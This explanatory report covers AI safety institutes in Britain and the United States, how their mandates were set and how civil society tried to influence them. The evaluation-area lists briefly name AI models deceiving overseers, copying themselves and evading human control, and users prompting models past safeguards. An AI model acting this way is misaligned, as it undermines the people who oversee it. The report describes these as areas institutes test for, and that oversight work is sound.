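# The mandates of AI safety institutes and whether affected communities can shape them

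## What AI safety institutes are and what influence over them would mean

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. These bodies usually sit inside a ministry or an existing public agency, employ engineers and scientists, and advise rather than regulate. Their names differ and keep changing. The British institute has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025, and the American one, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, is on its third name. The choice of what these bodies test partly determines which harms a government measures, so people affected by those harms have a reason to want a say in it.

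### Testing at the centre

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that they shared three functions: research, standards and cooperation. All three functions involved evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The British institute, for instance, tested whether models could help someone mount a cyberattack, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that a user could turn to harm, or could act on their own in ways people would struggle to control. It also tested whether users could prompt models into bypassing their safeguards.

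Research at an institute mostly means finding better ways to run such tests. Standards work turns one team's test into a procedure that others can repeat. Institutes also cooperate with companies, academics and other governments, and they now exchange methods through an international network (the Network) launched in 2024. In practice, the institutes divided the work. By October 2024, only the British institute had published substantial work on evaluations. The American institute had published detailed plans, and the Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use tests from abroad.

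Institutes especially want to test models before release. This pre-deployment testing usually happens under a voluntary agreement with the developer.

### Advice without enforcement

Most institutes cannot make a company hand over a model, change it or delay its release. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which excludes the United States and China, found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions. Only one of these bodies, the European AI Office, can act on what it finds, using its regulatory power under the EU's AI Act. The British institute has no statutory basis and tests the models that companies choose to submit. The American institute also relies on voluntary agreements with developers, according to its mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

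Where access is voluntary, companies also decide how much access testers get. Testers who can only send questions to a model learn less than those who can inspect its internals, and *AI Safety Institutes*, an analysis on the OECD's AI policy site, treats this difference as crucial.

An institute can still have influence without giving orders. Araujo and colleagues think government status probably helped institutes negotiate access, since companies that refused risked tougher rules. One country's guidelines can also shape another's, as when Japan aligned its AI guidelines for business with a risk framework that NIST published in 2023. NIST reports that the American institute has signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

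Araujo and colleagues see advantages in the lack of regulatory power, which kept institutes small, quick and full of experts. They argue that heavy procedure belongs with agencies that allocate budgets or distribute welfare, where transparency and fairness are paramount. This argument holds as long as an institute makes no decisions about people, but it weakens once a government buys, or an industry builds, according to the institute's tests, because the choice of test then affects people who had no part in it. The same study reports criticism of the tests themselves from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. They argue that common methods cover bias and fairness poorly, and that testing a model on its own reveals too little about its effects in the places that later use it.

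A group that persuades an institute to test for a harm therefore gets a measurement, which the institute may publish. The group gets a remedy only if somebody with legal power, or a company worried about its reputation, acts on the result.

### The four layers of a mandate

A mandate is what a government asks and allows a body to do. It has four layers, and different people can change each one.

| Layer | Who can change it | How easily |
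|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The legislature | Slowly, since it takes a majority and often years |
| Stated mission | The responsible minister or the head of government | Quickly, by announcement, unless a statute fixes the mission |
| Working priorities | The institute's leadership, within limits that the ministry sets | At any time |
| Budget and parent ministry | The legislature or finance ministry for money; the government of the day for the ministry | Yearly for money; seldom for the ministry |

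The layers diverged in the United States in 2026, when the American institute took a different name from the one a congressional committee had approved. In June the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill to write the institute into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In September President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The institute then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

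The British mandate changed just as easily. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, reports that it shifted twice within fifteen months, both times towards national security. Parliament had passed no law on compulsory testing by early 2026. A statute would slow such changes, but it would also lock in the mission preferred by the majority that passed it. A group that dislikes an institute's current direction may therefore do better to wait for a different majority before asking for a statute.

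Funding can change an institute's mandate in practice even when its stated mission stays the same. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the American institute for fiscal 2026, no more than Araujo and colleagues recorded for 2024/2025. The June bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient for the work the bill assigns and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal until the right amount was clearer. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to vote the money each year. An understaffed institute will drop some of its work, and is likely to start with work that nobody in the ministry is waiting for.

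An institute's parent body matters because it shapes the institute's working habits and daily contacts. Britain placed its institute directly in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) reports that Japan chose an agency under its economy ministry and Singapore designated an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University. The American institute belongs to a standards agency within the Department of Commerce, and its mission statement makes it "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research. The statement lists developers, evaluators and federal departments as partners but does not mention civil society or fairness.

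An institute's working priorities are the easiest part of its mandate for outsiders to influence, since a director can add a test without asking a minister to announce anything. Companies also influence these priorities, because an institute that depends on voluntary access can examine only what they submit. Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes publish a ranking of their priorities with the criteria behind it. People whose concern ranked low could then challenge its position or the criteria used.

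### Whose influence

Affected communities are people who bear the consequences of AI systems without building, buying or regulating them. Civil society means organisations outside government and business, such as charities, trade unions and rights groups, which may or may not speak for the people affected. The general public is everyone, including the many who use AI and are content with it.

Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, can bring the three into conflict. At the same committee session in June 2026, Representative Luz Rivas of California had planned to amend a separate bill, on how NIST measures data centres' energy and water use, to let NIST study the effects on surrounding communities. Roll Call reported that Rivas told the committee the majority had threatened to pull the bill if she offered the amendment, and she did not offer it. The chairman,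 Brian Babin, replied that he encouraged robust debate but that no member should assume an amendment would automatically get a hearing.

Households beside such a site may want it to draw less from their water supply, or to go elsewhere. An environmental organisation with members across the country may prefer one national measure of water use, even if it does nothing for that town. Much of the public uses the services the site runs and would rather not pay more for them. An official who consulted only the organisation, or only an opinion poll, would miss the households' concerns.

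### Routes of influence

A formal channel is a route that a law, rule or published procedure sets out. In January 2026, for example, the American institute asked for comments on draft guidance about automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* allowed anyone to email comments in any form until 31 March. The institute encouraged "all stakeholders" to write, though its examples were organisations that run evaluations and people who use the results at work, such as procurement specialists. It did not plan to publish the comments and did not promise to reply. The newest round opened in November with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and runs until 22 February 2027. It concerns tests of uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

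An informal channel depends on access or pressure, such as an invitation, an open letter, a grant or press coverage. For example, in May 2026 NIST held a workshop where more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and other communities discussed how to handle AI incidents. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the findings will shape its later work, including an update of its guidelines on responding to security incidents. A participant's influence there depended on being present and on who happened to listen. Informal influence need not be weak, since ten minutes with the right official may achieve more than a hundred emails. But people who work in the field get those ten minutes far more often than people whom a system has harmed.

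### Arnstein's ladder and four questions

The best-known scale for judging such channels comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defines participation as a redistribution of power and ranks eight forms of it by how much power citizens have over the result. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods.

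The two bottom rungs, manipulation and therapy, manage people while claiming to involve them. The next three are informing, consultation and placation. Arnstein called these tokenism because citizens may hear, speak and even advise, but officials still make the decisions. Real power begins with partnership, in which citizens can negotiate, and increases through delegated power to citizen control. On this scale, a public comment period is consultation, and a seat on an advisory board is usually placation.

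Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder simplifies. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, real programmes might need 150 rungs, and the same practice can sit on several of them. Her cases also show how much results can differ on one rung. She discussed both New Haven and Denver under consultation, but only Denver's plan changed. In New Haven, officials drew up a plan without residents, then called a large meeting and asked for a show of hands on each part, beginning with who favoured a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. In Denver, planners had assumed that people overcharged by local shopkeepers needed consumer education. Residents explained that those shops also gave credit and were often the only place to cash a welfare cheque, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead.

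So the rung alone does not settle whether a channel works. Four questions get closer, and they suit formal and informal channels alike:

1. Who may use it? The time and expertise it takes count as much as the written rule.
2. Must the institute answer? A published reply with reasons lets outsiders see which arguments carried weight.
3. Did anything change? This takes a before and an after, and some evidence that the outsiders caused the difference.
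4. Can anyone contest a refusal, for instance through an appeal, a court or an ombudsman?

In a hypothetical case, an institute publishes a draft guide to testing voice assistants and invites comments from anyone by email for sixty days. An association of people who stammer hears of the draft only in the seventh week, from a university researcher, and two volunteers write its comment over a weekend. The comment says that assistants cut the association's members off mid-sentence, and it asks for a test with recordings of stammered speech. The institute has no duty to answer and sends an automatic receipt.

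Unlike the draft, the final guide advises testers to include "a range of speakers", though this is less than the association wanted. Two companies had asked for similar wording, and because the institute did not publish the comments it received, outsiders can't tell whose request led to the change. No procedure lets the association challenge the omission of its test, but it can start again informally by writing to a newspaper or a member of parliament.

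## Britain founds the first institute, 2023

The British institute began as a taskforce. In April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced a team to study frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, with an initial £100 million from the government. The Frontier AI Taskforce explained in its first progress report that several of the risks involved national security, so its advisory board combined AI researchers with senior figures from the security community. By the end of October the taskforce had eleven partner organisations. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, grouped them in *Frontier AI Taskforce* under biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by models.

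Sunak announced the institute on 26 October. The taskforce became the institute on 2 November, the second day of an international summit on AI safety that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. Donelan presented the institute's founding paper to Parliament the same day.

### A mission about surprise

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute's mission is "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI improves faster than anyone had foreseen. This wording gives priority to harms that have not happened yet over existing ones that would not surprise the government, such as an algorithm cutting a courier's shifts for years.

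The paper's definitions were much wider. The government defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing many kinds of harm, including psychological, social and economic harm, to individuals or whole nations. The scope also included single-task systems with high potential for harm. A program that ranks job applicants could arguably have qualified, although the institute was to focus on the most advanced AI.

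The institute had three functions at the start: running evaluations, doing basic research on AI safety, and helping information pass between governments, companies, academics, civil society and the public. The government expected the first evaluations to cover four areas:

1. Dual-use capabilities, which could help someone commit cybercrime, acquire a weapon or run a large disinformation campaign.
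2. Societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, harm to privacy, psychological effects, manipulation and damage to democracy.
3. System safety and security, meaning how well a model's safeguards hold when someone tries to break them.
4. Loss of control, which covers a model's ability to deceive its overseers, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

So fairness was in the British mandate from the start. The government planned to do some of the societal testing after a model's release, using data on how people used it and reports of incidents. Later testing matters for discrimination, which may appear only when an employer or a landlord applies a model to real people. In its paper, the government said only that early evaluations would "likely" cover the four areas. But the AI Safety Institute did hire for this one, announcing in its third progress report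 that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was joining as a research director to lead the work on societal impacts. The institute kept its broad scope until 2025, when a later government renamed it and narrowed its work.

### Four offers to outsiders

The founding paper also cautiously suggested several ways for people outside government and the AI companies to take part.

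| Offer | Wording |
|---|---|
| Platforms for the collective input of outsiders into model training and risk assessment | One of the "possible examples" of tools |
| A process for academics and the public to report harms and vulnerabilities in AI systems already in use | Something the institute "could" support |
| A panel of experts from different regions and disciplines to assess risks and to red-team models (attack them in order to find weaknesses) | Something the institute "could" support |
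| A chance for "a broad range of partners" to comment on the first research agenda | Something the institute "expects" to arrange |

The platforms were the most ambitious idea. Elsewhere in the paper, the government wrote about processes that would allow broader input into "core development decisions", which companies normally make alone. Such a platform might count as partnership on Arnstein's ladder, but only if the developer had to act on what people told it, and no developer had agreed to that. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a summary by the technology industry's trade body, lists the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to help steer AI, as one of the institute's partners. It is unclear whether the partnership produced a working tool.

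The reporting process would have been the most useful offer for people whom AI had already harmed. Anyone could have used it, expert or not, and it could have alerted the institute to harms its staff had not thought to test for. The government noted that several of its ideas for exchanging information had parallels in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety. But it offered only to support the creation of a reporting process, and did not say who would run it or whether anyone would have to respond to reports. It is also unclear whether the process was ever set up.

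At the summit, governments agreed to commission a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairing the writing group. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* describes an international advisory panel of nominees from 30 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU. They include Canada's chief science adviser and a computer science professor from São Paulo, and part of their task is to promote the report's findings at home. This panel does not fulfil the offer of a red-teaming panel, which the founding paper described separately. The advisory panel's members also speak for the governments that nominated them, whereas a panel for assessing risks could have included people chosen for their knowledge of a particular harm.

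It is also unclear how widely the institute consulted on its first research agenda. The founding paper listed academia and civil society among the institute's planned collaborators. Donelan's *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter sent to a House of Lords committee the same day, repeated the sentence almost word for word but named only government and the private sector. The omission may simply have been careless shortening.

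The government made some firmer commitments, writing that the institute "will" form partnerships with leading academics and civil society organisations and "will" convene expert communities to advise on evaluations. The institute also kept the taskforce's advisory board. In its *Fourth progress report*, the AI Safety Institute described the board as "National Security, technical and other specialists" and named Bengio, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser among its members. The companies' place was even more secure, because the institute's research depended on access to their models. The government was already working out how the companies would share expertise, possibly by lending staff, and how they would respond to the institute's findings. Civil society organisations had also offered to lend staff, but the institute did not depend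 on anything they had.

### A unit inside a ministry

*Established AI Safety Institute*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, records the institute's creation as an executive act by the technology secretary. Parliament passed no law to create it. The institute was part of her ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and had no separate legal existence. Its founding document was a command paper, a policy document that a minister lays before Parliament and that takes effect without a vote. Donelan told a committee of MPs that the government expected no AI bill in that session, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

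The paper stated that the institute "is not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The institute's evaluations would not certify any system as safe.

The taskforce had also been responsible for finding new uses of AI in public services. That work stayed in the ministry as a policy function, Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023). The split separated the testers from colleagues whose job was to promote AI. It also meant that little of the institute's work would concern a person with a complaint about a government department's algorithm.

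The government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024/25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. The funding was generous, but it too rested on a ministerial promise. The institute had no founding statute obliging it to consult anyone, publish its reasons or hear appeals. Donelan could add discrimination to the list of evaluations, and a successor could remove it, without asking Parliament.

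### The guest list at Bletchley Park

The summit drew far more public criticism than the founding paper did, and much of it concerned who attended. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, said there would be around 100 attendees because the venue was small and the government wanted a focused discussion. Nine days before the summit, Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit* (2023) reported that the ministry would not say who was coming. Officials replied that it was normal not to confirm attendees so far ahead.

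The official list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 46 bodies under academia and civil society, 40 from industry, 27 governments and seven multilateral organisations. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the industry group had headquarters in the United States. The first category was a loose one, so its size is a poor guide to how well civil society was represented. At least seventeen of its 46 entries are universities or parts of universities. It also includes the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder set up by the British government, and Cohere for AI, the research lab of a company that also appears under industry. A few of the remaining organisations work mainly on harms to particular groups, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, but the list includes no trade unions.

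In June 2023 a parliamentarian asked in a written question how the government would ensure representation for "those who have experienced algorithmic harm", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In October Baroness O'Grady, a former head of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), asked whether the summit would deal with automated hiring and firing, and whether ministers planned to invite the TUC, the federation of most British unions. The minister, Viscount Camrose, answered that the summit was "not focused on AI's impact on the labour market and workers' rights", according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2023). He thanked the unions for their contributions so far but did not say whether ministers planned to invite the TUC.

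### The open letter

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The TUC, the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, coordinated the letter. Adam Cantwell-Corn (2023) set out Connected by Data's case in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories called the summit a closed event and "a missed opportunity". They objected to its focus on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They pointed instead to people fired by algorithm, people profiled by lenders based on identity or postcode, and people under biometric surveillance.

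They asked for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to harm, both at the summit and in the work that followed. This would have covered the institute, which Sunak had announced four days earlier. But the passages Cantwell-Corn quotes contain no specific request about the institute, such as a board seat or a duty to consult.

Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists among the letter's signatories Amnesty International, Liberty, several British unions and the International Trade Union Confederation, whose affiliates have 191 million members. Those members did not vote on the letter, but unions have a better claim than most campaign groups to speak for affected people, since they answer to members whose employers already use AI to hire, schedule and dismiss workers.

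Some affected people did speak that week at the AI Fringe, a series of side events. At one conference a voice artist described losing work to models trained on recordings from casting sessions, for which nobody had asked consent. A representative of the postal workers' union described software that required more deliveries per shift for the same pay. *AI as Co-Pilot?* (2023), by the Institute for the Future of Work, which helped organise the event, reports both accounts. Connected by Data also convened a panel of members of the public from across England, who followed the summit for a week and questioned experts. The panel recommended, among other things, a British system of AI governance "that places citizens at the heart of decision making" (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, 2023), but nobody at Bletchley Park had to respond to its recommendations.

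### The communiqué from inside

Some guests also had criticisms. On the first day of the summit, seven organisations and five individual researchers among them issued a joint statement, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). According to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, the dissenters made up about one in ten participants. The signatories called for enforcement of existing laws, new powers for regulators and a means of redress for people harmed by AI. They also admitted that, as "a limited few", they could not speak for all the communities affected.

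The communiqué contained advice for any new institute. The signatories wanted it to study AI where people use it as well as in the laboratory, and to consider whether AI was the right tool for the job. They wanted research that informs policy to be independent of industry, with regulators and researchers setting the terms of access to data and systems. They also argued that the need for more research should not delay basic protections such as mandatory testing.

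The founding paper came out the next day, so the communiqué can hardly have influenced it, but the government had gone some way towards the first request. It planned tests after release and studies of how AI affects society, though it did not offer to ask whether a given use of AI should exist. The two sides were far apart on independence. The government promised in the paper that evaluations would be free of commercial pressure, yet the institute would depend on access that companies granted voluntarily. The government disagreed outright on mandatory testing. Sunak had said in a speech the week before, which Computer Weekly quotes, that it made no sense to write laws "for something we don't yet fully understand". The institute was meant to provide that understanding first.

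The critics wanted different things. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried that a narrow focus on long-term harms would distract from the effects AI already had on people's rights. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who was not at the summit, told Scientific American that even a broader list of risks might help companies at people's expense. She would first ask how to protect people, and only later what the technology might do badly. An institute could address much of Givens's concern by adding a test for bias. That would do little to meet Mitchell's objection, which is harder to address because an evaluation normally starts from a model and what it can do.

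### The government's case

One of the government's two defences of the summit was a division of labour. In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government said it would concentrate on misuse and loss of control because these needed an urgent international conversation, while the OECD, the Council of Europe and others were already working on further harms. It added that this was "not to minimise the wider societal risks". This is a fair reason for giving a two-day meeting a narrow agenda, but it does less to explain the guest list, since people who study or suffer present-day failures of AI may also know something about how safeguards fail.

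The other ground was prior consultation. The day after the open letter appeared, the government updated an account of its preparations, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, the government counted 24 events and "hundreds of individuals, businesses and society organisations". Its partners for the public dialogue were two national academies (the Royal Society and the British Academy), the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, techUK and the Founders Forum. Participants had raised bias, discrimination and job losses, and some had asked for more engagement with citizens. But the government's summary does not identify who held each view or which views changed a decision. Before the summit, Stephanie Hare had objected in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit* that official events with the academies, techUK and the Turing Institute could not replace the expertise of unions,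 civil liberties groups or children's rights organisations.

Ministers kept to this position afterwards. In a written answer of 28 November, Saqib Bhatti said the government had "engaged widely" so that the summit would reflect diverse perspectives (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

### What changed

Outside pressure probably had some effect on the summit before the open letter appeared. In PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the plan had at first been "very much about existential risk and biosecurity". He said it widened slightly over the summer, as the government received feedback, to include misinformation on a scale that could damage democracy. IFOW also states that some civil society guests were invited after widespread concern about a narrow guest list. Both organisations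 had an interest in believing that pressure works, but Birtwhistle's account fits the published programme, and the change he described was smaller than his organisation wanted.

The second day was also a little more open than critics had feared. Byline Times had expected civil society to miss the closing session with the prime minister, but according to the UK government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, "a number of civil society leaders" joined ministers and company heads that day. The release included endorsements of the institute from seven AI and technology companies, several governments, two technology trade groups and university leaders, but none from a union or a rights organisation.

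If outsiders influenced the institute's work, they most likely did so in the second of its four evaluation areas, societal impacts. The taskforce's partnerships had centred on security and deceptive models, and the summit's agenda on misuse and loss of control. The founding paper added societal impacts to these concerns. In its account of the 24 events, the government wrote that the institute would explore risks "including those raised across our stakeholder discussions", and gave bias as an example. This is equally consistent with outsiders having put bias on the list and with officials having already decided to include it, then citing the consultation in support. The open letter came only three days before the paper, too late to explain a whole area of work.

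The demands for power went unmet. The new institute kept the taskforce's advisory board, and neither the unions nor the public gained a guaranteed seat or a right to a reply. Organisations that already had access fared better. The UK government's participants' list for the next summit, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), again includes the Ada Lovelace Institute. Outsiders could not fully check who had attended the first summit. In January 2024 the MP Andrew Western asked for the names of each organisation's and government's representatives. The answer, in StreetGuide's *AI Safety Summit* (2024), was that officials were still making sure a more detailed list complied with data protection law.

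## The American institute opens a consortium and public comment, 2023 to January 2025

On 2 November 2023, the day Donelan presented the British institute's founding paper to Parliament, NIST invited organisations to join a consortium that would support a new American institute. While the British government had mostly listed things it could do for outsiders, NIST set up two formal channels for them, consortium membership under contract and public comment on draft guidance, and had used both within a year.

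### An institute created to carry out an order

President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, three days earlier. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without Congress's approval. The administration created the institute to support the Department of Commerce's duties under the order, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024).

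One of those duties was to produce guidelines to help developers red-team their models, especially "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), work across many kinds of task, and could perform well at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The institute later built its guidance on misuse around this definition, which a model would not meet merely by treating tenants or job applicants unfairly.

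NIST's call for members, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), listed AI fairness among 17 kinds of expertise the agency wanted. It also listed "socio-technical methodologies", which study an AI system together with the people who use it or live with its decisions. NIST wrote that keeping the public safe required guardrails "informed by community stakeholders across various levels of our society". A rights group could therefore offer the institute expertise in fairness, but the list did not commit the institute to test for discrimination.

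In May 2024 the institute published a strategic vision with three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices, and support the institutions and communities that work on it. None of these goals mentioned rights or equity. The U.S. Department of Commerce did mention human rights in its announcement, where it expressed the hope that "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust" would write the rules for AI. This hope concerns which countries write the rules and gives no particular standing to a tenant or worker within them.

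### Joining the consortium

Applicants sent NIST a letter of interest describing their intended role, their expertise, and the products, services or data they would use in the work. The original announcement set a deadline of 2 December (NIST, 2023), but the agency accepted letters until 15 January 2024. After that date it took no new letters, but organisations that had already sent one remained eligible, and NIST notified them when it selected or declined them, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). NIST received more than 600 letters, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, and selected from the complete ones on a first-come, first-served basis.

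Each selected organisation had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and outside partners. Under a CRADA, the laboratory can share staff and facilities but cannot pay its partners. NIST expected members to contribute technical expertise, models, data, products, project infrastructure, or space for researchers and workshops. Organisations that the law barred from signing a CRADA could join under a separate agreement if NIST allowed it.

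The call was open to interested organisations that could contribute these things. A software company could easily meet that condition by sending an engineer and counting the time as a business cost. A tenants' association would have had to present its members' experience as technical expertise, get a lawyer to read the contract, and spare somebody to do unpaid research.

In February, NIST (2024) published the first member list, which had 224 names. NIST did not sort the names by type, so the groups below are approximate.

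| Type of member | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 | 52% |
| Universities and their research centres | 38 | 17% |
| Rights, labour and community organisations | About 12 | 5% |
| Others, including trade associations, think tanks, technical non-profits and state agencies | About 57 | 25% |

By December 2024 the consortium had more than 290 members, according to GW Engineering's *GW TAI Hosts Reception for U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium*. That was still fewer than half the number of letters NIST had received.

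Civil society's share of the membership would be well above 5% if think tanks and technical non-profits were counted, but few of those answer to people whom AI has harmed. The smaller group that excludes them did include organisations with a real constituency, such as the National Fair Housing Alliance, the civil rights organisation UnidosUS and Queer in AI. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, was a provisional member, whereas the guest list at Bletchley Park had included no unions. Workday and Eightfold AI, whose software employers use to sort job applicants, were also members, so the consortium brought together companies that sell such systems and groups that speak for people subject to them.

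Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that the institute could not work "in a bubble separate from industry and what's happening in the real world", FedScoop reported. UnidosUS said it joined because the fairness of a technology depends on the rules behind it. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) described fears that the institutes' ties with companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it deals with. Half of the consortium's members were companies, which did little to calm these fears.

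### Who set the agenda

The consortium had five working groups by June 2024, which NIST (2024) listed in slides for a meeting of its advisory committee:

- risk management for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content
- synthetic content, such as AI-generated video
- evaluations of what models can do
- red-teaming
- safety and security

According to the slides, the groups' job was to "sustain, scale, and implement" elements of the executive order. None of the five groups was specifically about discrimination. The first was the most likely place to raise it, since NIST also had guidance on the risks of generative AI, and the institute referred developers to that guidance on bias.

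Members had some say over research. NIST's page on the consortium lists prioritising research that could improve understanding of AI's effects on society and the economy as one of its tasks. But the agency had set nine areas of work in its call, before anyone joined. Most concerned guidelines, benchmarks, test environments and tools. The rights groups' knowledge was most relevant to the eighth, which was to explore "the complexities at the intersection of society and technology", including how people make sense of AI. NIST did not offer members a vote on the agenda in either document, and it warned that it could not guarantee to use every submission.

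Members met online for most of the year. They first met in person on 7 December 2024 at the University of Maryland, where they reviewed the year's work and discussed research priorities for 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. The presidency changed six weeks later, so these priorities had little time to take effect. The consortium survived, although NIST changed the consortium's language in the 2025 reorganisation.

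Most members lacked the bargaining power that partners have on Arnstein's ladder, although the arrangement resembled partnership in that members and officials did the work together. The leading AI developers had bargaining power because the institute needed access to their models, and by September 2024 it had testing agreements with some of them.

### The listening session

On 13 September 2024 the institute's leaders and staff met academics and civil society organisations at a listening session to gather advice before the Network's first meeting that November. The Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, hosted the session. Alondra Nelson, who heads the lab, moderated it with Christine Custis.

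Fifteen organisations took part in the listening session, including six universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation, the Equiano Institute from South Africa, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which had published the communiqué at Bletchley Park. The National Fair Housing Alliance came closest to representing a particular group of people harmed by discrimination, and no union attended. Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat remarks but not attribute them. The Institute for Advanced Study's published account, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024), therefore does not link requests to organisations.

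The participants accepted that security risks could have far-reaching effects in future, but they wanted the institute to work on present harms as well. Some cited the example of an AI system failing in a water supply and endangering a community's health. Others mentioned bias in language models, and argued that such harms might grow if nobody dealt with them. Four months after the strategic vision appeared, the participants were also asking the institute to explain how it would carry out its mission.

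Participants made several requests for feedback loops. They wanted to know how developers had used the institute's test results in building the next version of a model. They also wanted continuing exchange between the institute, academia, industry and civil society. As precedents, they pointed to the drafting of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and to the Christchurch Call, a campaign against terrorist content online that had combined informal outreach with formal requests for comment.

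The most concrete proposal was a system for reporting harms. Participants suggested that the institute could design templates and tools so that reports from many places would go into one database for independent analysts. They also suggested that governments might offer civil society incentives to contribute. The proposal resembled the reporting process that the British government had floated a year earlier, but the possibility of compensating organisations for their time was a useful addition.

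A few participants questioned the format. They thought governments should examine how AI, and talk about AI safety, shift power between groups, rather than just ask civil society to describe harms. Others wanted more kinds of people to count as experts. Ethnographers, for example, could help test models in languages that developers neglect, where a misread nuance might also let someone get around a safeguard. One participant observed that safety depends on the people and the place involved, so it is not a property of the model. To act on this, an institute would have to test models in places such as a benefits office, which costs far more than running a set of questions on a computer.

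The institute does not seem to have published a reply. Civil society experts did attend the Network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. According to NIST's *Fact Sheet* (2024) on the launch, the governments announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, the results of a joint test, and a statement on risk assessment. Participants in Princeton had asked for work on synthetic content, but the consortium had a working group on the subject by June, so their request probably did not cause the spending.

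### First draft of the misuse guidance

The comments on NIST AI 800-1 are easier to trace, because there are two drafts to compare and many commenters published what they sent. The U.S. AI Safety Institute released the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024 and took comments until 9 September. The draft was voluntary guidance for developers on how to stop people from deliberately using their models to cause harm. Its seven objectives ranged from anticipating misuse before a model exists to publishing how the developer manages the risk.

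The institute limited the scope to threats to public safety, including weapons, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images made without the subject's consent. It excluded "other important risks from foundation models, such as bias, discrimination, and hallucination" (false statements that a model presents as fact). It referred developers to the AI Risk Management Framework, its profile for generative AI, and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights for those risks.

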